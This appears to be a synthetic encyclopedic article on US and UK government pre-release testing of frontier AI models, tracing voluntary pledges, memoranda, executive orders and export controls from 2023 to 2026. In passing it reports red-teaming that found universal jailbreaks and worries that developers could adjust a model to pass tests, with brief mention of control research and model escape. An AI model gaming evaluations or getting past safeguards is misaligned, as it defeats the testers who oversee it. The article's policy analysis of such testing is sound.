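# Government pre-release testing of frontier AI models: voluntary agreements, their reversals, and whether markets could replace them

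## What pre-release testing is and why governments ask for it

Pre-release testing is the evaluation of an AI model by someone outside the company that built it, before the company releases it to the public. Official documents often call this "pre-deployment evaluation". Since 2023 governments, chiefly those of the United States and the United Kingdom, have asked the leading AI developers to hand over new models for testing, above all to learn how well the models can break into computer systems. Almost all of this testing depends on agreements that either side can drop and executive orders (a president's written instructions to federal agencies) that a president can revoke. People disagree about whether companies would test enough if no government asked, and about what kind of law, if any, would make the testing last.

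Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. The category changes as the technology advances, so testers have to guess in advance which new models will belong to it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, described using the amount of computation used in training as a rough guide, and conceded that this could miss other systems that pose risks.

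Before companies sell a frontier model, they train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that catch such requests or the answers to them. Testers want to know what the model can do with these safeguards off, because a thief would have that version, and how hard it is for an ordinary user to get around them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave American and British government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), this let the testers develop an attack on an easy target first and then refine it against harder ones.

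### The agencies

Two civilian bodies have done most of the publicly known testing. The American one is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The British one, UK AISI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

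Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives three security agencies a role.

- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's electronic intelligence agency. Its director decides, by a classified process, which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models."
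- The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The NSA director has to consult the National Cyber Director on that decision.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and utilities. The NSA director consults its head too.

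Government agencies disagree about which of them should do the testing. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described a struggle in May 2026 between the Commerce Department and the national security agencies. Formally, they divide the work by whether it is classified. The center's mission page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations, while the NSA director controls the classified threshold.

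### What counts as release

A developer's own staff use a new model first. The company may then open it to selected partners and later, if at all, to everyone. Sometimes partners and the public get different versions on the same day. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer restrictions, for approved partners only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 as carrying extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Governments can also push a company to release a model to selected partners first. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the Trump administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the federal government had vetted.

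"Before release" can mean two different deadlines. CAISI's agreements with developers provide for evaluation before a model is publicly available, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The voluntary framework under Order 14409 uses an earlier deadline. The government could examine a covered model for as long as 30 days, and only then would the developer share it with other "trusted partners," meaning companies and agencies that may use a powerful model ahead of its general release. A test that finished after partners had started using the model, but before the public could, would meet only the first deadline.

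Neither deadline limits what a company does with a model in-house. The evaluation group METR argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that spies or criminals can steal a model before anyone outside the company has used it, and that employees can misuse it. Testing before release does little about theft. This is a fair criticism of relying on such tests alone, but the case for them still holds where the danger comes from members of the public using the model.

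### Why not test afterwards?

The case for testing before release is strongest for open-weight models. Their developers let anyone download the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall such a model once it is released, and that users can get past its safeguards by training it further. A business that has downloaded one can keep running it indefinitely, so any later restriction would probably affect only future models, as Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* observed of Chinese models.

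Most developers of leading American models, however, keep the weights and sell access over the internet, so they can switch a model off. Anthropic did this on June 12, 2026, when a government directive led it to disable two models for every customer. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), one of them had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

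Shutting down models like these does not take back what users have already obtained from them, such as a working tool for breaking into a network. Nor does it stop a thief who has copied the weights. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, notes that whoever holds the weights can run the model without restrictions or modify it for malicious purposes. A shutdown also hurts every customer who has come to depend on the model, which presumably makes officials and companies slower to order one.

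Governments have the least early access to the models for which early testing would matter most. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its GLM-5.2 model in June 2026. CAISI has assessed the model, but Z.ai could not have recalled it whatever the assessment found.

### What a government tester can and cannot add

Developers test their own models, and some also hire outside specialists. The clearest thing a government adds is secret knowledge. Information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risk alone, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The company therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy. With the department's laboratories, they built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless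 ones with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. Testers in other fields also need to know how a real attack would proceed and who might attempt it to judge which of a model's abilities are dangerous, and the AI Security Institute notes that this often takes highly sensitive information.

Such information has to stay on secure networks, which governments already run. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from other agencies can take part. But this advantage is not yet fully in place. Some tests need a model's weights, and a government computer that holds them becomes a target for foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed building CAISI a facility cut off from outside networks, and warned that the center could not safely host models at all without sufficiently secure computers.

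A public body also has no product to launch, so it can choose which risks to examine without considering a sales schedule, and its findings carry weight for that reason. It still has other interests, though, and is harder to make independent of the government of the day than of the company. The American center's mission includes guarding US companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November 2026 that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

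A government tester can also compare unreleased models from different companies, which developers cannot do because they don't get to examine their rivals' unreleased models. This lets the tester see whether a worrying result is peculiar to one company or true of the whole industry. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. It also compares American models with Chinese ones, work that the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) singled out for praise.

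There is some evidence that government testing helps. Government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and Anthropic writes that it restructured its defenses as a result instead of patching that one vulnerability. The company is describing its own partnership, but it is also admitting a specific weakness.

Governments have little manpower to add. CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Even the much larger center that the Federation of American Scientists proposed would have only 80 to 150 technical staff and between 128 and 512 advanced chips for its secure cluster, while a single data center of the developer xAI has 200,000. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the gap in chips matters less than its size suggests. Time is a tighter constraint.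 The AI Security Institute estimates that a light automated check takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that the deepest tests, which use human experts, can take several weeks. Thirty days therefore leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

Testers also cannot stop a release. CAISI's agreements are voluntary, and Order 14409 expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for a licensing requirement. A company can decline testing altogether. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, though it gave access to similar American organizations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. A completed test does not certify a system as safe. UK AISI considers the science too young for anyone to vouch for a given system's safety.

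### Three dangers, one of them dominant

The American center's mission page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of risks its evaluations should cover. UK AISI's work on misuse covers the same risks. In each case, the worry is that a model could give someone with modest skill expert help.

Biological weapons were an early concern. In 2025 evaluators could not rule out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 might help novices make them, and Anthropic added safeguards. Discussion has since shifted mostly to offensive cyber capability, a model's ability to find weaknesses in software and use them to enter or damage computer systems, partly because models have improved at it so quickly. They completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by late 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In May 2026 a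 version of Anthropic's Mythos became the first model to get through both of the institute's simulated networks (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), models of this kind led the White House to change course after it had promised to leave AI alone.

Cyber ability is also easier to measure than biological ability. A tester can have a model attack a practice network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can safely check whether a model's advice would produce a working pathogen, so biological tests have to use substitutes. Defenders can also use early access to a model that finds software flaws to repair those flaws before attackers can exploit them.

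The threshold in Order 14409 reflects this shift. It covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking would not meet it.

### The ladder of instruments

Governments have used, or could use, five kinds of instrument to get models tested. They differ in how binding they are and who can end them.

The weakest form of commitment is a public pledge. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to government testing, and the AI Security Institute later reported "real engagement" from them. A company can end its pledge by ceasing to honor it, though it would face some embarrassment.

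A memorandum of understanding puts the cooperation in writing, usually without legal penalties for leaving. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises UK AISI priority access to the company's frontier models for 36 months. Both this memorandum and the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* state that they are "voluntary, not legally binding."

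An executive order such as Order 14409 directs federal agencies. It does not by itself oblige companies to do anything, and the president would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to require licenses, as Just Security explains. The president who signed an order, or any successor, can revoke it. President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on the first day of his new term, as Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes.

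Government action becomes truly compulsory when it uses an existing statute. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic was an export control, a Commerce Department rule that restricts giving listed technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It required a license before any foreign person could use the two models. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The Commerce Department can lift such a control, a court can strike it down, and Congress can change the law behind it.

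A new statute written for the purpose is at the top of the ladder. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury notes, but Congress has not. Only the legislature that passed a law can repeal it, but courts can overturn it, and Congress can override a state's law. A bipartisan draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026 would have temporarily suspended some state AI laws.

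Compulsory measures have not so far lasted longer than voluntary agreements. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024 and were still running in May 2026, in renegotiated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The export control on Anthropic's models took effect on June 12, 2026, and the Commerce Department had lifted it by June 30, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

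## 2023 and 2024: from public promises to the first signed agreements

### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, President Biden brought seven AI companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight voluntary commitments, the first about testing. The White House fact sheet, held in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes internal and external security testing before release, some of it by independent experts.

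In the full text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised "red-teaming" for every major public release within scope. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The dangers they agreed to look for already included help with biological weapons and with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The text adds that such cyber abilities could be useful to defenders and "might be appropriate to include in a system."

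A company could have kept the whole pledge without giving any government official access to an unreleased model. The outside testers in the first commitment are "independent domain experts," and the text lets the companies choose them. A separate commitment mentions governments as one of the parties with whom companies would share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

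The scope was also narrow. The July commitments that mention particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that was still catching up could release its best model yet without these commitments applying to it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), closed this gap by comparing a new model with the same company's most advanced existing one.

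Both versions were to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. The Biden administration described the July commitments as a first step toward binding obligations and planned to pursue legislation, which Congress did not pass.

### Britain asks for the models themselves

Britain had already gone further, at least in the promises it obtained. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. Each agreed to give the government access to new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes." The negotiators had agreed on that wording but not on what it meant in practice.

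Officials first asked for the models' weights. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and giving them to one government would lead others, democratic or not, to ask for the same. It soon became clear that the testers could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The government dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that they should never have made it.

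Testing through a company's own servers also meant that the company's staff could watch. Some researchers worried that a developer who saw the tests could adjust a model to pass them without removing its unsafe behaviors. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information.

The testers used harmless stand-ins instead. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. The workaround was sensible, but it kept British testers from putting secret knowledge, their main advantage over the companies, directly into their questions.

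### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and the leading developers backed a statement on testing. China had joined the summit's general declaration but was not part of this smaller group.

The companies committed to very little in the statement, which the UK government published as *Safety Testing* (2023). They and the governments recognized the importance of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, both before and after deployment. Most of the specific plans were for governments to invest in their own testing capacity, share results where they safely could, and work toward common methods. No company promised to hand over a particular model or set a date for doing so. The statement also gave each government a role in ensuring outside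 evaluations of models developed in its own country, which for most of the companies present was the United States.

Ministers described the arrangement in firmer terms. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. A week later the technology minister, Paul Scully, told Parliament in a written statement that the companies had made commitments to work with the new British institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, House of Lords, 2023).

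The company leaders quoted in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) welcomed the institute in general terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called government capacity to measure AI models critical and looked forward to "partnering closely" with the institute. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he was excited to see it launch. Neither mentioned handing over a model. Sunak argued in the same release that the public should not rely on companies "to mark their own homework."

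The companies probably gave spoken assurances without anyone settling the details. In November 2023 that suited both Sunak, who could announce an agreement, and the companies, which kept their freedom. It was much less useful to the testers, who aimed to be ready for the models due in 2024.

### Order 14110 makes reporting compulsory

Two days before the summit opened, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which made one kind of disclosure mandatory. An executive order alone does not bind companies, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. The Commerce Department already surveyed defense-related industries, and the order extended this approach to AI.

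Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models," which are highly capable general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks. Unlike the July commitments, which were voluntary, these reports were required by law. Companies had to disclose their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected the weights from theft, as well as how the models performed in red-team tests and what they had done to make the models safer.

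The order used computing power to decide who had to report. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, if the machines were in one place, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a cluster of that speed would reach the main threshold for models in about twelve days. The government would therefore learn of clusters that could train a reportable model, even if nobody had yet used them to do so.

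Section 4.2 required companies to report test results, but it did not require them to give the government a model, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to block a model's release. At first, companies could also largely decide whether to test. NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on a few subjects, including biological weapons and software vulnerabilities, so a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

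*AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) described the administration preparing to put the requirement into effect in January 2024. The companies had agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so officials could not easily have compared results across developers. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies needed "to meet that bar." The reporting rule set no such bar, and if a report showed that a model was dangerous, officials would have needed some other power to act on it.

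After a pilot survey, the department moved to make the reports routine through a proposed rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced on September 9, 2024. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent them further questions. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models. President Trump revoked the order behind it a little over four months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

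The order also gave the Commerce Department much other work on AI, and the department created the body now known as CAISI to help with it. The department announced the new institute during the Bletchley summit, in *At the Direction of President Biden, Department of Commerce to Establish U.S* (2023). The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for testing and for recognizing AI-generated content. It did not yet have an agreement with any developer.

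### Spring 2024: the promised access falls short

By spring 2024 the British arrangement looked unreliable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies the social effects of AI, published *Safety first?* on May 17, 2024. *Safety first?* lists Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having promised UK AISI access before release. It also cites press reports that three of the four major developers had not provided the access UK AISI had requested for their latest models.

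Outsiders had no good way of checking whether developers had cooperated with testing. UK AISI often kept its results private, and sometimes even the fact that it had tested a model. TIME revealed only in January 2025 that UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before launch. Two people with knowledge of that test said it found no significant risks beyond those already known.

The other companies fell short of what Sunak and Scully had described, but they could argue that they had not broken their word, because the Bletchley statement did not specify which models they would share, how early, or with what level of access. A vague promise is hard to enforce, even through embarrassment, because the company can say it meant something else.

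The Ada Lovelace Institute also objected that UK AISI could usually send prompts to a model but could not inspect its training data. The version it tested might also differ from the one that went on sale, since small later changes can override safety features. UK AISI also had no legal power to block a release or attach conditions. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to a drug company setting the standards for its own trials while the regulator had no power to refuse approval, and concluded that testing is "only meaningful" with statutory approval powers.

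This goes too far, because a tester without such powers can still help a developer fix a weakness it finds in a model's safeguards, as later happened at Anthropic. The point about access is harder to answer, because a tester without legal powers depends on the goodwill of the company it is testing. Irving acknowledged to TIME that in a purely voluntary system, it is hard not to want to preserve good relations.

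### Seoul: companies set their own limits

At the next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, a larger group of sixteen companies signed a longer list of promises. The signatories included Zhipu.ai, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable unless the company reduced them. A company that could not keep the risks below its thresholds promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all."

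The promise not to release a model went further than anything in the White House or Bletchley texts, but each company would write its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them. Governments had a small part. Companies should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate," including ones by their home governments, and should explain how, "if at all," governments were involved in assessing their risks.

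The Seoul commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Nine of the sixteen signatories were American and none was British (Google signed for its London-based subsidiary, DeepMind). Britain had the most advanced government testing program in the world, but it was not the home government of any signatory. Companies could still work with UK AISI, since the text also mentions other bodies that their governments consider appropriate, but the commitments did not require any of them to do so.

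Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic gave UK AISI the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before its release in June 2024, and UK AISI shared its results with the American institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision*. The two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding that spring. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reported that they planned to develop tests together, consider exchanging staff, and carry out at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model. They had not yet promised to test an unreleased model together.

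### The August 2024 agreements

On August 29, 2024, the American institute announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The terms in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* are brief:

- **Access.** The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from each company both before and after public release.
- **Research.** The institute and the companies would work together on how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and on how to reduce those risks.
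- **Feedback.** The institute planned to suggest possible safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with UK AISI.

These were the US government's first written agreements of this kind with AI developers. Access after release matters because developers keep changing models already on sale and users keep finding new ways around the safeguards. Working with UK AISI also helped the much smaller American institute.

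NIST's announcement does not define a "major" model, say how many days before release the testers would get one, or mention model weights or versions without safeguards. It gives the institute no veto and does not require the companies to delay a launch if the testers find something or have not finished. It also does not commit the companies to follow the institute's suggestions or the institute to publish its findings. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding.

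Both companies had reasons to sign. They had publicly supported outside testing, and they would get free, useful advice from government specialists. The timing may also have played a part. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) noted that California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI development broadly. Companies that already cooperate with a federal tester can argue more convincingly that they do not need a state regulator. This is only a guess about motives, but companies tend to find voluntary agreements more attractive when the alternative is a law.

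The agreements did not replace Order 14110, which required companies above the computing threshold to report their own test results. The agreements let government staff run tests themselves, but only for as long as the two companies were willing. No American law, order or agreement in 2024 required companies to allow such testing.

In October 2024 Biden also issued a national security memorandum directing the American institute to test new frontier models and to work with the NSA on classified evaluations. Those evaluations could use the secret knowledge that British testers had kept out of their prompts. But the memorandum did not require any company to supply a model.

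### The first joint tests

Both institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on October 22, 2024. This was their first joint test of an unreleased model, and it came less than eight weeks after the announcement of Anthropic's American agreement. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the testing and adds that METR made an independent assessment.

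The institutes' "joint" testing consisted of "separate but complementary tests," according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, cyber capabilities, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. For biology, only the American results appeared.

If two teams using different tasks reach similar conclusions, the result is less likely to come from a quirk in one set of questions. But if their scores differ, it is hard to know whether the tasks or the testers' methods are responsible. The safeguards tests also required judging whether each of the model's answers was harmful, and the American team built an automated grader that used a language model to do this (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Automated grading lets a small team check many more answers, but any mistakes the grader makes will carry over into the results.

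The institutes found that Claude outperformed all the other models they compared it with on software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research. They also found that users could "routinely" get past its built-in safeguards with jailbreaks, according to TIME's summary of the results. The second finding was more important for anyone worried about misuse. If ordinary users can easily remove a model's safeguards, testing the model without them gives a better idea of what the public will be able to do with it.

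The institutes published their findings on November 19, after Anthropic's customers had been using the model for four weeks. A test like this can still influence the developer before launch if the developer hears the results early enough, but results published after the release cannot help a customer decide whether to adopt the model on the first day. UK AISI also generally did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings, citing security and intellectual property, so it is hard to tell how much difference these early tests made.

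OpenAI's o1 was next, in December 2024. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering, which makes a model harder to test because its performance can depend on how much time and computing power the tester allows. OpenAI reported the testing in its launch documents. Within four months of signing, both companies had given government testers a major model before its release.

Testing before release was still the exception. UK AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, but TIME could identify only three that it had tested before launch: Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

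The testers were cautious about what they had shown. Finding a dangerous ability is good evidence that a model has it, but testers may miss one because they run out of time or ask in the wrong way. Irving told TIME that greater confidence would take far more resources, and that some of the necessary experiments could only be done inside the companies, at least with the access UK AISI then had. UK AISI did not have the equipment or expertise to study a frontier model's weights, but Irving did not rule out asking for them again.

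The findings about Claude and o1 are now of mainly historical interest, since by May 2026 a model could break through entire simulated networks.

At the end of 2024, UK AISI was working on capability thresholds that could trigger stricter regulation when a model reached them, but Britain had no such regulation in place. Before winning the election that summer, the Labour Party had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by January 2025 it had not brought any to Parliament.

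## 2025: a new administration revokes the order but keeps the agreements

The US government had two ways of learning about unreleased models. Order 14110 legally required developers to report on them, and OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily let the government test theirs. Donald Trump revoked the order within hours of returning to the presidency on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement, but the voluntary testing continued.

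### The end of compulsory reporting

Trump revoked Order 14110 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), an order that canceled 78 of President Biden's orders and memoranda. It lists the AI order between one on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Its statement of purpose attacks diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism" and does not mention AI.

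The 2024 Republican platform had already promised to repeal the order, saying it hindered innovation, according to Shepardson's *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump supporter, had warned of "onerous regulation" while China pressed ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, called the order too long but declined to name anything damaging in it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025).

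Agencies had already carried out much of the order by the time it was revoked, including writing the reports it required. Companies' reporting duty, however, was supposed to continue with each new model. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) described an immediate halt to the requirement that companies share safety test results. The Commerce Department had only proposed its rule on quarterly reports. Had it finished the rule, the new administration would probably have needed a separate procedure to withdraw it, which would have taken longer.

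The companies' reports were confidential, so it is hard to say how much officials learned from them or how much the government lost. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that the public knew little about how the exchanges had worked.

The same order put other parts of Biden's AI policy at risk. Trump told the heads of two White House policy councils to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders, and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. He also gave his national security adviser 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. That review included the October 2024 memorandum, which had directed the American institute to test frontier models. The institute, which the Commerce Department had created to help with Biden's order, was an obvious candidate for closure.

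### The institute loses its director and then its name

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left on February 5, a year after her appointment. She had overseen the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) observed that her departure left the institute's direction open. Its parent agency, NIST, also lost staff in early 2025, when the administration dismissed recently hired employees across the federal government. These losses seriously threatened the institute, which depended on a few specialists, even if nobody formally abolished it.

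On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." He also promised that CAISI would keep commercial AI systems "secure to our national security standards" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The next day Paulo Carvao, writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, called this language "somewhat contradictory" (Carvao, 2025).

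Lutnick's complaint applies more to Order 14110 than to the institute, which worked through voluntary agreements and guidance and so had not limited any innovator. The law firm Steptoe points out that CAISI has no power to issue regulations either.

Lutnick gave the center six main tasks:

- write guidelines on AI security with the rest of NIST, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security;
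- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow the adoption of foreign systems;
- look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways of controlling a system);
- develop evaluation methods and run tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad, against foreign regulation and in favor of American leadership in technical standards.

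The second task preserved the testing agreements. It also required CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks," which would make it harder to justify work on dangers nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a model escaping human control.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation, speed and competition. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name," in a statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carson's group wanted the center to survive, so it had a reason to stress continuity. But the work of that summer showed that he was right about the testing of American models. Carvao was right about the center's public role, which came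 to focus much more on beating China.

### What the AI Action Plan asked of CAISI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on July 23, presents the repeal of Order 14110 as an achievement and says the order foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime." But it also devotes a section to government evaluation of frontier models. It says the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also argues for testing American models first, because American companies lead and their models are a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have.

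The plan recommends that CAISI lead evaluations of frontier systems "in partnership with frontier AI developers," with help from agencies that know about weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI should also assess adversaries' systems, build and update national security tests, and recruit leading researchers. Elsewhere, the plan calls for CAISI to publish studies of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points, host at least two meetings a year on evaluation methods, and work with the Pentagon's research agency on understanding and controlling AI systems. This last task makes CAISI's focus less narrow than the June wording implied, since research on control is largely about risks that have yet to materialize.

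None of this required companies to do anything. The plan consists of "recommended policy actions," and its testing section sets no deadline, budget or number of days of access. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI put the testing section first but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. CAISI already had more work than its small budget could comfortably support, and the Federation of American Scientists called that funding "precarious."

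The plan still made the center politically harder to close. After July, an official who wanted to close it could no longer just call it a leftover from Biden, and would have had to explain who would do the work that Trump's own strategy had assigned to it.

### Britain changes one word and signs three memoranda

Britain had dropped the word "safety" four months before the Americans did, on February 14, 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance had attacked "onerous" regulation of AI. British ministers may well have made the change with Washington in mind, although the institute's best-known tests had dealt with biological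 and cyber risks from the beginning.

The government announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on the same day. It signed one with OpenAI in July and another with Google DeepMind in December. These were broad partnerships about using AI in public services and attracting investment, and work with UK AISI was only one part of them. The clearest promise on testing is in the Google DeepMind memorandum, which includes 36 months of priority access.

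The memoranda mostly recorded existing relationships, since UK AISI had tested a major model from each of the three companies before the British government signed any of them. But they also gave the companies something to lose. A developer that wants to sell to the British state or build data centers in Britain has a reason to stay on good terms with the state's testers. The government, in turn, may hesitate to publish an embarrassing result about a company it is courting.

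### What the testers found

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two institutes. The tests went deeper than those of 2024 and focused more on the defenses around a model than on what the model could do.

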